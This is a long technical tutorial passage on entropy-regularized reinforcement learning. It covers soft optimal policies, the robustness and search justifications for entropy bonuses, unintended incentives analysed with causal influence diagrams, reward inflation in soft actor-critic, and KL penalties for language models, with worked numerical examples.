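π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

The equation for V(s) is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the highest Q-value instead. The soft value lies between that maximum and α ln|A| above it, where |A| is the number of actions. Q also includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to receive later, so the agent has a reason to seek states where acting randomly loses little reward.

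The warehouse robot has only one action in each corridor, so it earns no entropy bonus there, and its Q-values at the fork are still 0.9 for left and 0.81 for right. With α = 0.1, the value at the fork is V = 0.1 × ln(e⁹ + e⁸·¹) = 0.9341. The probability of going left is exp((0.9 − 0.9341)/0.1), which is the 71.1% mentioned earlier.

### Temperature and the scale of the rewards

Under the best policy, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(ΔQ/α), where ΔQ is the first action's Q-value minus the second's. Suppose the robot has a third route worth only 0.3.

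| α | Route worth 0.9 | Route worth 0.81 | Route worth 0.3 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 71.0% | 28.8% | 0.2% | 0.873 |
| 1 | 40.6% | 37.1% | 22.3% | 0.733 |
| 10 | 34.1% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 0.677 |

With α = 0.1 the robot uses both good routes and almost never the bad one. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (Cohen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) notes that such policies tend to show all the reasonably good behaviours. With α = 10 the robot uses all three routes almost equally often.

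Levine notes that a temperature of α has the same effect as multiplying every reward by 1/α. In ordinary reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 10 for a parcel instead of 1 doesn't change the best policy. With an entropy bonus and α = 0.1, the same change raises the probability of the best route from 71.0% to 99.99%. The effect of α therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale α too. Many programs avoid this problem by letting the designer choose a target entropy and adjusting α automatically until the policy reaches it.

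### Where the method came from

Several lines of research led to these equations. In 2007, Emanuel Todorov studied control problems in which a cost based on KL divergence makes the Bellman equation linear. The equation here is also linear if each move has only one possible result and there is no discounting, because exp(V(s)/α) is then a weighted sum of exp(V(s′)/α) over the next states. Starting in 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy to infer people's rewards from their behaviour. A model that gives every route some probability can account for a driver who sometimes takes a slower one. In 2018, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft actor-critic, which applies the method with large neural networks. One network learns the soft Q-values, and another learns a policy close to exp(Q/α).

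### Control as inference

Levine derives the same policy from probability theory. At each step he adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to exp(r). This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive, which he can ensure by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. He then works out how the agent probably acted, given a yes at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each history is proportional to its probability in the environment multiplied by exp(total reward). If each action always has the same result in a given state, the resulting action probabilities are exactly the soft optimal policy for α = 1.

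Exact inference goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can use a corridor worth 1 for certain, or a goods lift that yields 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The lift is worth 0.4 on average, but exact inference values it at ln(0.1e⁴ + 0.9e⁰) = 1.85. It also raises the probability that the lift pays off, given that the robot took it, from 10% to 86%. These conclusions are correct if all one knows is that the run went well, but they are a bad guide to action because they treat the robot as if it could influence whether the lift pays off.

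Levine's remedy is to keep the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the policy to bring it as close as possible to the inferred distribution. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces an exact answer with the best one of a restricted kind. It maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of all those yeses, and that bound works out to expected reward plus entropy.

Maximizing the likelihood itself would be a different objective. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that the likelihood is the expected value of exp(total reward), so maximizing it favours risk. It depends only on outcomes, so some deterministic policy maximizes it.

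| Method | Probability of taking the lift |
|---|---|
| Maximize expected reward | 0% |
| Maximize expected reward plus entropy, α = 1 | 35% |
| Exact inference | 70% |
| Maximize the likelihood | 100% |

### Three usual justifications

The derivation shows how one might arrive at an entropy bonus, but it gives no reason to want the resulting policy. Eysenbach and Levine examine three common reasons and find a weakness in each.

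Researchers often say that the bonus helps the agent explore, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also train random policies without it. In many papers, researchers train a random policy and then test a deterministic version of it, which suggests that they never wanted the random policy itself. They treat the bonus as a training aid even though it is still in the objective when training ends. The deterministic version may not be the best deterministic policy, because the Q-values behind it include future entropy bonuses that it will never receive.

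An entropy bonus can also lead to poor exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem with 1,000 actions, only one of which has an unknown reward. Of the known actions, one gives a reward of 1 and the other 998 give very slightly less. The unknown action either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, so trying it once reveals which. An agent with α = 1 values the unknown action at 0 and each of the others at about 1, so it tries the unknown one about once in 2,700 choices. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world at random according to the agent's beliefs and takes the best action for that world, needs two choices on average to try it. The entropy bonus does worse because it spreads choices according to estimated value, regardless of how much the agent could still learn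 from each action.

This example also weakens the appeal to probabilistic inference, since the probability that an action is "optimal" in Levine's model isn't the agent's degree of belief that the action is best. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a modified version, K-learning, accounts for the agent's uncertainty. Maximizing the likelihood leads to risk-seeking, which maximizing the lower bound avoids. Eysenbach and Levine separately object that if people have to replace the likelihood with a bound to get sensible behaviour, the likelihood probably wasn't what they wanted to maximize.

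Finally, entropy seems to make optimization easier by smoothing the objective. Eysenbach and Levine object that this doesn't explain why solving a smooth but wrong problem should give a good solution to the original one. When α is small, the bound on lost reward, α ln|A|/(1 − γ), partly resolves this objection. But it shows only that the error from the bonus is tolerable, and gives no reason to use a large α.

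### An adversary who alters the rewards

Eysenbach and Levine's own answer is that entropy solves certain problems in which the reward is uncertain. Their first result relies on a fact about any two distributions π and q over the same actions:

−Σ π(a) ln q(a) ≥ −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖q), so they are equal only when q = π. The entropy on the right is therefore the lowest value that the left side can take for any q. Putting this into the objective for a single choice gives

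Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) [ r(a) − α ln q(a) ].

The expression in square brackets is an ordinary reward for action a. A hypothetical adversary knows the agent's action probabilities but not which action it will draw. The adversary must add −α ln q(a) to each reward, and it chooses the probabilities q to minimize the agent's average reward. Its best choice is q = π, which adds the least to the actions the agent takes most often. When the task has several steps, the adversary does the same in every state.

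The earlier choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with α = 1, shows what this does:

| Probability of the better action | Altered reward, better action | Altered reward, other action | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | unlimited | 1 |
| 90% | 1.105 | 2.303 | 1.225 |
| 73.1% | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| 50% | 1.693 | 0.693 | 1.193 |

An agent that always takes the better action gets nothing from the large reward the adversary has put on the other action. When the agent takes the better action 73.1% of the time, the two altered rewards are equal, so it can't gain by changing its probabilities. The soft Bellman equation gives the same policy.

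However, this adversary is unusual because it never lowers a reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that each altered reward is easier to do well on than the original. The adversary can't choose the original reward, on which the agent earns 0.731, well below the "guaranteed" 1.313.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, solve this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, which chooses all actions equally often. With two actions and α = 1, this subtracts ln 2 = 0.693 from every policy's score. The best policy stays the same, but the adversary now lowers the better action's reward from 1 to 0.620 and raises the other from 0 to 0.620. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which it lowers the two rewards, with a negative number for a rise. The adversary has to satisfy

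½ exp(Δ₁/α) + ½ exp(Δ₂/α) ≤ 1.

The agent earns at least 0.620 on average under any alteration that meets this condition. Making no alteration also meets it, and the agent then earns 0.731. If the agent always took the better action, it would be guaranteed only 0.307. A team that trains with an entropy bonus and then deploys the deterministic version therefore loses this protection.

The condition also makes the protection narrow. With α = 1, the adversary can't lower either reward by more than 0.693, and it can lower one only if it raises the other. An entropy bonus therefore hedges against ranking the actions wrongly, but not against overrating them. Suppose the designer overestimated the better action, which is really worth 0.5, while the other is worth 0 as expected. The left side of the condition is then 1.32, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the agent earns only 0.366. For the guarantee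 to cover this mistake, the other action would have to be worth at least 1.05.

Brekelmans and colleagues also resolve a puzzle about the temperature, α. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, raising α shrinks the set of altered rewards, which would seem to make a more random agent less robust. In the KL version, raising α enlarges the set, as one would expect, but lowers the guaranteed score. A designer would more naturally start with the errors they fear, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) do. They derive the penalty that protects against a given set of possible reward errors.

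*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the adversarial reading to every objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, including ones that reward imitating an expert. It proves that the best policy for such an objective is also optimal for the worst-case reward, which is an ordinary, fixed reward. In the example above, this fixed reward can't replace the entropy bonus. It makes both actions worth the same, so every policy is optimal for it and the agent has no reason to choose the 73.1% policy over any other.

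### Searching without memory

Eysenbach and Levine's second result involves no adversary. Suppose a lost parcel is on shelf A with probability 0.8 and on shelf B with probability 0.2. The robot checks one shelf per run until it finds the parcel, but it forgets each run before the next begins, so it has to choose between the shelves with the same probabilities every time.

If the parcel is on shelf i and the robot checks that shelf with probability πᵢ, it needs 1/πᵢ tries on average. Averaging over the shelves gives

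expected tries = Σ pᵢ/πᵢ.

The average number of tries is smallest, given that the πᵢ sum to 1, when the slope pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for every shelf. This makes πᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the robot should check A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It then needs 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 tries on average.

| Way of searching | Expected tries |
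|---|---|
| Check A, then B, remembering the first result | 1.2 |
| A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | 1.8 |
| A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 | 2 |
| A and B equally often | 2 |
| Always A | infinite |

An agent that always checks shelf A never finds the parcel when it is on B, which happens one time in five. With n shelves, choosing each shelf as often as the parcel is there, known as probability matching, takes n tries on average, the same as choosing every shelf equally often.

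Eysenbach and Levine open with evidence that animals from ants to pigeons match probabilities. They also mention a comparison in which Yale students nearly always did so, while rats almost always chose the likelier option. Their search result only loosely explains probability matching, because the best memoryless search spreads its choices more evenly than matching does.

An entropy bonus with α = 1 produces the best search if the reward for checking shelf i is ½ ln pᵢ, because exp(½ ln pᵢ) = √pᵢ. In an experiment with ten random problems of five options each, agents with this reward converged on the best search. Few designers would think of that reward. A more natural one is the probability of finding the parcel, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With α = 1 this happens to work almost as well, with an average of 1.80 tries. With α = 0.1 the robot checks B only once in about 400 runs, and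 the average rises to 82 tries.

For tasks with several steps, the result also requires a policy that produces histories in proportion to √p, which a given environment may not allow. Eysenbach and Levine concede that their general proof doesn't show how to find the right reward.

### When a goal about outcomes calls for a random policy

In both results, the goal concerns only outcomes. In one, the agent must collect a reward that someone else may alter, and in the other it must find a parcel in as few tries as possible. The best policy for either goal is random, and an entropy bonus can produce it. A designer can therefore have a good reason to use a policy-dependent term without valuing randomness for its own sake.

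Uncertainty alone doesn't justify randomizing, though. If the robot had only one try, it should always check A, where it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent unsure which of several rewards is the true one can average them, weighted by their probabilities. The average is another ordinary reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it.

The adversarial result applies only when an adversary sets the rewards in response to the agent's action probabilities, before the agent draws its action. Burglars who study the patrols roughly fit that description. A fixed mistake in the reward doesn't respond to the agent's probabilities, though a cautious designer may still want a worst-case guarantee.

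The search result holds only if the target stays in place, the agent can't learn from its failures, and the score counts tries. If someone moved the parcel at random before every run, the robot should always check A and would need 1.25 tries on average. If the parcel stayed in place and the robot could remember where it had looked, it would need 1.2. Eysenbach and Levine call the lack of memory a strong assumption but think it is realistic where failing at one task tells the agent nothing about which task is the right one. Their own example is a doctor who tries one treatment after another, but the assumption seems rarely to hold there, since doctors keep notes. It fits better when someone samples answers from a language model in separate conversations until one passes a test, because no attempt has access to the earlier ones.

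A designer should check these conditions before relying on either result. By the same arithmetic, any policy that gives every option some probability is the best memoryless search for targets whose probabilities are proportional to π². So a trained agent's randomness is always optimal for some search problem, just as Shah's twitching robot always maximizes some utility. The result supports the bonus only if the designer can specify the targets and their probabilities independently of what the agent does.

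When the designer can list the possible rewards, Eysenbach and Levine offer a more direct method. They look for a single reward whose entropy-regularized score is a lower bound on the agent's return under every reward on the list, then make that bound as high as possible. In their tests on problems with five actions and five possible rewards, the agent's worst-case return averaged 91% of the best possible, compared with 60% for choosing actions at random and 56% for scoring each action by its lowest value under any of the rewards.

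### Robustness to a changed environment

So far only the rewards have varied. In a later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), the same two researchers prove a result about environments that respond differently to the agent's actions than they did in training. To do well on a positive reward r in a range of altered environments, the agent should train with an entropy bonus on a more pessimistic reward,

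(1/T) ln r(s,a) + (entropy of the next state),

where T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, and the second part favours places where the environment is already unpredictable, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. The agent's score on this reward then gives a lower bound on its worst-case score for r.

In the theorem, an adversary alters the environment within a budget at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a higher α gives more protection. The paper's experiments support this. In one, the researchers knocked a puck off course while a simulated robot was pushing it. All the agents did well when nothing disturbed the puck, but only the one with the highest α coped with the larger disturbances.

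In another test, the robot had to put a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, the agent trained with the entropy bonus still succeeded but the ordinary agent didn't, and at larger distances both failed. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary agent had learned only one.

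Training with an entropy bonus has a different effect from adding random noise to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task, the entropy-trained agent moved precisely past penalized areas and varied its route only after passing them, so it often got around a new obstacle. With added noise, the ordinary agent could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized areas.

The theorem has practical limits. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine measure changes to the environment in an unusual way, and say that entropy may not protect against the kinds of change that engineers usually consider. Still, on standard tests with altered masses, agents trained with a high α performed about as well as, or better than, those trained with two considerably more complicated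 methods designed for robustness.

### When precision matters

An agent can vary its actions safely only where many actions are good. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates the risk when few are. In its example, half of the agent's first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The agent should go to the good state and take only the actions that give a reward of 1.

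The original example has a continuous range of actions, but the same effect appears with 20 separate actions. With α = 1 and no discounting, the soft value of the good state is about 1 + ln 2 = 1.69, because the agent can choose freely between two good actions. The soft value of the bad state is −1 + ln 20 = 2.00, because the agent can choose freely among all 20. The soft optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state 58% of the time, even though it always loses 1 there and would almost always earn 1 in the good state.

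Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on their version and found that its average first action settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, which they ran without this objective, learned to go to the good state. They also trained both algorithms to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified model of the aircraft but always failed with a realistic one, while PPO succeeded.

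In the 20-action version, the bad state has the higher soft value only if the temperature α is above 0.87, so lowering it would fix the problem. But no single temperature is safe for every task. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in any environment with continuous actions, adding certain states can make any chosen behaviour at a given point optimal under the entropy objective, without changing the best policy for the reward. The error is in the objective, so longer training would only bring the agent closer to the wrong policy.

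## Finding the unintended incentives of an entropy bonus

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the agent goes to a bad state because it can act freely there, an incentive the designer never intended. A designer can look for such incentives before training by drawing a diagram of how the agent's decision affects the objective.

### Drawing what a decision affects

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find unintended incentives. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, the quantities the agent maximizes (its utilities), and any other relevant variables. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

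One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The path through opinions is a problem, because the system might earn more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. To define it for any variable X, let U be the total utility. Let U(X_d) be what the utility would be if X took the value that decision d would give it, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, some d makes

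E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In the example, suppose the user sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. A diagram with no such path therefore rules the incentive out, whatever the numbers are. When there is a path, whether the incentive exists and how strong it is depend on numbers that the diagram doesn't contain. The designer has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram correctly. The theorem covers a single decision, so to analyse one step of a longer run, the designer treats the agent's later policy as fixed.

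### Cutting a path

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this idea. The designer chooses a default action and a "delicate state", the part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after the default action. The action's other effects count as usual.

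In their illustration, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the objective scores every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it has no incentive to cause.

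Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender, where it slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method also needs a simulator or extra assumptions when effects take more than one step, since experiments alone can't separate the causal paths.

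### The path to later bonuses

To apply the method to an entropy bonus, let the decision be the action probabilities that the agent uses at the current step. Leaving aside the immediate reward for the action, the paths to the objective are:

probabilities now → bonus now

probabilities now → next state → later task rewards

probabilities now → next state → later bonuses

The path to the current bonus makes the current choice more random, as most designers intend. The path to later task rewards creates the usual incentive in reinforcement learning. The path to later bonuses is easy to overlook. The agent collects those bonuses only in states it reaches, so it has an incentive to reach states where it will act more randomly. If the later policy is fixed, its entropy in each state is a fixed number, so the later bonus works like an ordinary reward for visiting that state.

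Suppose the warehouse robot chooses one of two rooms and then acts once inside it. The narrow room has one action, with a reward of 1, and the open room has ten actions, each with a reward of 0. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the narrow room has a soft value of 1, because a single action has no entropy. The open room has a soft value of 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.151. The entropy bonus in the open room therefore exceeds the task reward in the narrow room, and the best policy enters the open room 57.5% of the time.

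Only acceptable actions add much to the agent's entropy in a room. If nine of the open room's actions were worth −20 instead, the agent would almost never take them, and its policy there would have almost no entropy.

A path-specific objective would score both rooms as if they led to the same later bonus. That bonus then cancels out, and the narrow room is better by 1. The robot still chooses somewhat randomly, because the current bonus remains:

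| α | Enters the open room, later bonuses included | Enters the open room, later bonuses removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 26.9% |

Cutting the path ensures that the better room is always the more likely choice, but it doesn't make the robot choose that room every time.

### Counting the same action twice

Listing the same action twice doesn't change the best achievable return in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it does with an entropy bonus. In the earlier choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with α = 1, the agent takes the better action 73.1% of the time. If the designer lists the worse action ten times, perhaps because the robot can turn right at ten speeds that all have the same result, the probability of the better action falls to e/(e + 10), or 21.4%.

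*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. When each action has only one possible result, this is equivalent to merging all the actions that lead to the same state. Each action then earns −ln of the total probability of reaching that state, rather than −ln of its own probability. In the example, the better action's probability returns to 73.1%.

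Their algorithm trains a network to predict which action the agent took, given a state and the one that followed. It doesn't need to predict the next state. If several actions could explain the change between the two states, they are redundant. In one test, the agent starts at the bottom right of a building with four rooms, and the goal is at the top left. They added extra copies of the action "right", which an ordinary entropy bonus would encourage the agent to use. They report that their method worked there and on standard video games and simulated robots.

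Merging actions one step at a time doesn't remove every duplicate, because different sequences of actions can also have the same result. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) gives the example of an agent that builds molecules from fragments. If the agent can build one molecule by adding its fragments in two different orders, it is twice as likely to build that molecule as an equally good one that it can build in only one order.

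The problem is extreme in language models, because each step offers a whole vocabulary of tokens. Suppose one token is worth 1 and every other token is worth 0, with α = 0.1. The best policy would choose the right token 99.995% of the time against a single alternative, but only 18% of the time against 99,999. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds that entropy bonuses cause a large bias in training language models. Its remedy is to compute the entropy over a restricted set of tokens and adjust the bonus's weight automatically. If the set contained the right token and 19 others, the best policy would choose the right one 99.9% of the time. But someone has to choose the set, and the paper calls that choice crucial.

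### An agent that avoids finishing

The number of steps in a run can matter as much as the number of actions. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. It loses 0.05 at each step until it reaches the right end, where the run stops. The best plan is to go straight there, which loses at most 0.2 in total.

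The agent's action is a number from −1 to 1. Values of 0.8 or more move it right, and lower values move it left. For a continuous action, entropy uses probability densities in place of probabilities, and a uniform choice over this range has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. With α = 0.2, this gives the agent a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each step before the end is worth about +0.09 instead of −0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run would be worth about 9, which is more than the agent would get by finishing.

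Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. The bonus raises the reward for every step before the end of a run but adds nothing afterwards. It can also lower the reward, because the entropy of a continuous action can be negative. If the same action ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, the uniform choice would have an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61, and the bonus would subtract 0.32 from the reward at each step. The agent would then have an incentive to end the run early, even in a task where it should stay alive. Changing only the units of the action can therefore reverse the incentive.

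### Entropy reward and entropy cost

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in both of its networks, the critic, which estimates action values, and the actor, which sets the action probabilities. Yu and colleagues distinguish an *entropy reward*, which goes into the critic's estimates of future value, from an *entropy cost*, which affects only the actor's update. Dropping the entropy reward and keeping the cost changes the actor's target to

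Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + αH(π(·|s)),

where Q now contains task rewards only. The entropy in this formula belongs to the current state. It is the same whichever action the agent draws, so it can't favour an action for leading to a state with more entropy. In the diagram, this removes the path to later bonuses and leaves the path to the current one, just as the path-specific objective did for the two rooms.

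Yu and colleagues compared three versions of the algorithm:

| Version | Entropy in the actor's update | Later entropy in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, the original | Yes | Yes |
| SACZero | Yes | Yes, after subtracting its running average |
| SACLite | Yes | No |

SACZero removes the incentive to prolong a run, because an average step no longer earns a bonus. The agent still has an incentive to seek states with more entropy than average. In the robot example, subtracting the same number from the bonus in each room still leaves the open room with the larger bonus.

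On the chain, the original algorithm with a fixed α made almost no progress, while both variants learned to finish. The original also learned to finish when it adjusted α automatically, but it took longer.

The same incentive appeared in a more realistic task, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the run. After about a million training steps with the original algorithm, the robot did the splits. It neither fell nor moved forward, so it could collect bonuses until the time limit of 1,600 steps. The bonuses began to shrink soon afterwards as α fell, but at two million steps the robot still hadn't fully stopped doing this. With both variants, it stopped quickly. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACLite did better than SACZero, so the incentive remaining in SACZero probably did harm as well.

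This is a good reason to doubt that a small final α makes the bonus harmless. An annealed bonus doesn't change the best policy, but training may already have led the agent to a policy it can't easily move away from.

### Do the benefits depend on the entropy reward?

If runs never end, a constant bonus adds the same total to every policy, so reward inflation should vanish. Yu and colleagues checked this by letting the agent stay at the right end of the chain indefinitely, and all three versions then solved the task. But on two of four robot-arm tasks without an end state, pushing a box and picking one up, the original was still much worse than SACLite. On the pushing task, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, which suggests that the critic could not easily track the changing average bonus. On the picking task, SACZero did better than the original but worse than SACLite, so the differences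 in entropy between states seem to have misled the agent too.

On four standard locomotion tasks, however, the three versions performed about equally well. On eight tasks from another collection, SACLite did much better on three and about the same on the rest. Across all the experiments, the entropy reward rarely added any benefit over the entropy cost alone.

That includes robustness. Yu and colleagues repeated a navigation test like Eysenbach and Levine's, in which an obstacle appears only after training. Over 500 runs, SACLite averaged 9.68 and the original 9.46. One small task isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that the agent gets around new obstacles because its actions vary, and that it doesn't need a reward for reaching states where they can vary.

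Later work on discrete actions supports the same conclusion. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, investigated why the algorithm performs badly on Atari video games although it works well for robots. Removing entropy from the critic, with no other change, greatly improved results across 20 games. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the modified algorithm scored 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard method for such games. When the entropy term was also removed from the actor's objective, the score was about zero, so that term was essential.

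However, Asad and colleagues found that the original version could also do well if they tuned a fixed α for each game. Automatic adjustment towards a target entropy caused much of the trouble. Since few designers want to tune α separately for every task, Asad and colleagues recommend keeping automatic adjustment and leaving entropy out of the critic. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about robots that learn from camera images. It tested entropy in both the actor and the critic, and found that using it in the actor generally worked well and was easier to tune.

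Another option is to constrain entropy instead of rewarding it. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) builds the constraint into the network's output, so the agent gets no bonus for seeking open states. But a required level of randomness could still be dangerous in states where only one action is safe.

### Comparing two critics

Comparing the two uses of entropy is also a way to find unintended incentives in a trained agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same data as the original but without entropy, then looked for states where the two critics disagreed about the best action.

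In one such state, a simulated car was about to leave its track at high speed. The ordinary critic gave high ratings only to a small range of actions that braked and steered the car back. The soft critic rated steering further off the track more highly, because the agent could act more randomly there. The data already contained enough information to find the right action, so a lack of exploration didn't cause the failure.

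Zhang and colleagues then changed the algorithm to use the ordinary critic wherever the two critics differed greatly. This mostly corrected the behaviour of both the car and the quadrotor. This result is better evidence against the entropy reward than their comparison with PPO, because PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways. Adjusting α automatically helped in only some of the difficult tasks, presumably because it applies the same α in every state. They don't recommend the two-critic method as a practical algorithm, since it is hard to compare the critics reliably when there are many possible states and actions. It could still be useful as a diagnostic in the few states where a mistake would be serious.

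In the 20-action version of the example with good and bad states, with α = 1, the best policy goes to the bad state 58% of the time if entropy is included in the critic. If entropy is only in the actor's update, the good state is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad one −1, so the agent goes to the bad state 12% of the time. A designer who needs precision would still want a lower α.

### When the bonus still helps

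The same misleading values can help an agent escape from a poor policy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a wall stood between the agent and the goal. The agent trained with PPO moved towards the goal and got stuck at the wall, whereas the one trained with soft actor-critic found the way around. In another task, a one-legged robot leaned forward riskily. Its ordinary critic gave this a low value at that stage of training, but the lean led to faster hopping later.

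Sometimes the designer wants the incentive to keep options open. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) combines an entropy bonus with a large penalty for failure. An agent beside a cliff has three safe moves instead of four, so its maximum safe entropy there is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 rather than ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This gives it an incentive to stay away from the edge, and a higher α makes it stay further away.

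Massiani and colleagues tested this by training agents without disturbances and then adding random noise to their actions. In one task, the agent had to hold a pendulum as close as possible to an angle of 40 degrees without letting it fall past 90. Agents with a higher α held it closer to upright and withstood much stronger noise, so the researchers advise against annealing the bonus when robustness matters.

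An agent with only an entropy cost should also keep some distance from the cliff, because its critic's value estimates reflect the falls that its random moves would cause. But it has less reason to prefer a place with many safe moves over a place with few.

The protection reduced the agents' reward, and a hopping robot moved more slowly as α rose. Some versions of the robot stood still and collected the reward for staying upright, which is safe but useless. The failure penalty also has to grow with α, since a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty. Because the bonus counts duplicate actions as separate options, a designer who relies on it should first check the action list for duplicates.

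Designers of language-model agents also still use the bonus for exploration. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that kept repeating nearly identical searches, and whose entropy fell sharply during training while their reward was still below what they could achieve. Because an agent should become less random as it finds better behaviour, the paper's method intervenes only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate until the reward levels off again. Using the bonus only when there is evidence of a problem limits how long it can mislead the agent.

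## What a KL penalty asks the agent to do, and how to implement it

An entropy bonus is poorly suited to language models because it rewards every kind of variety. A KL penalty instead compares the model with a reference policy, so the thousands of tokens that the reference almost never writes have almost no effect. Listing an action twice also has no effect, as long as the reference splits the action's probability between the copies. A model that copies the reference gets no penalty or bonus from the KL term, so the term gives it no incentive to make a run longer.

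### The best policy under the penalty

Let x be a complete answer from a language model, r(x) its reward and π₀ the reference policy. A policy's score is

Σ π(x)r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)].

Define a number Z and a policy π* by

Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

As with the entropy bonus, solving the second line for r(x) and substituting the result into the score leaves

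β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

This is highest when π equals π*. If the reference is uniform, π* is the soft optimal policy of the entropy bonus.

Suppose the reference gives a good answer, worth 1, with probability 0.01, and otherwise a poor answer, worth 0. The penalty's weight then determines how far the good answer rises:

| β | Factor by which the odds of the good answer grow | Probability of the good answer |
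|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 |

Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and where it happens depends on the reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggests choosing the share of correct answers, μ, and working out β from it. If the reference is right with probability A, and rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

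1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A)/A].

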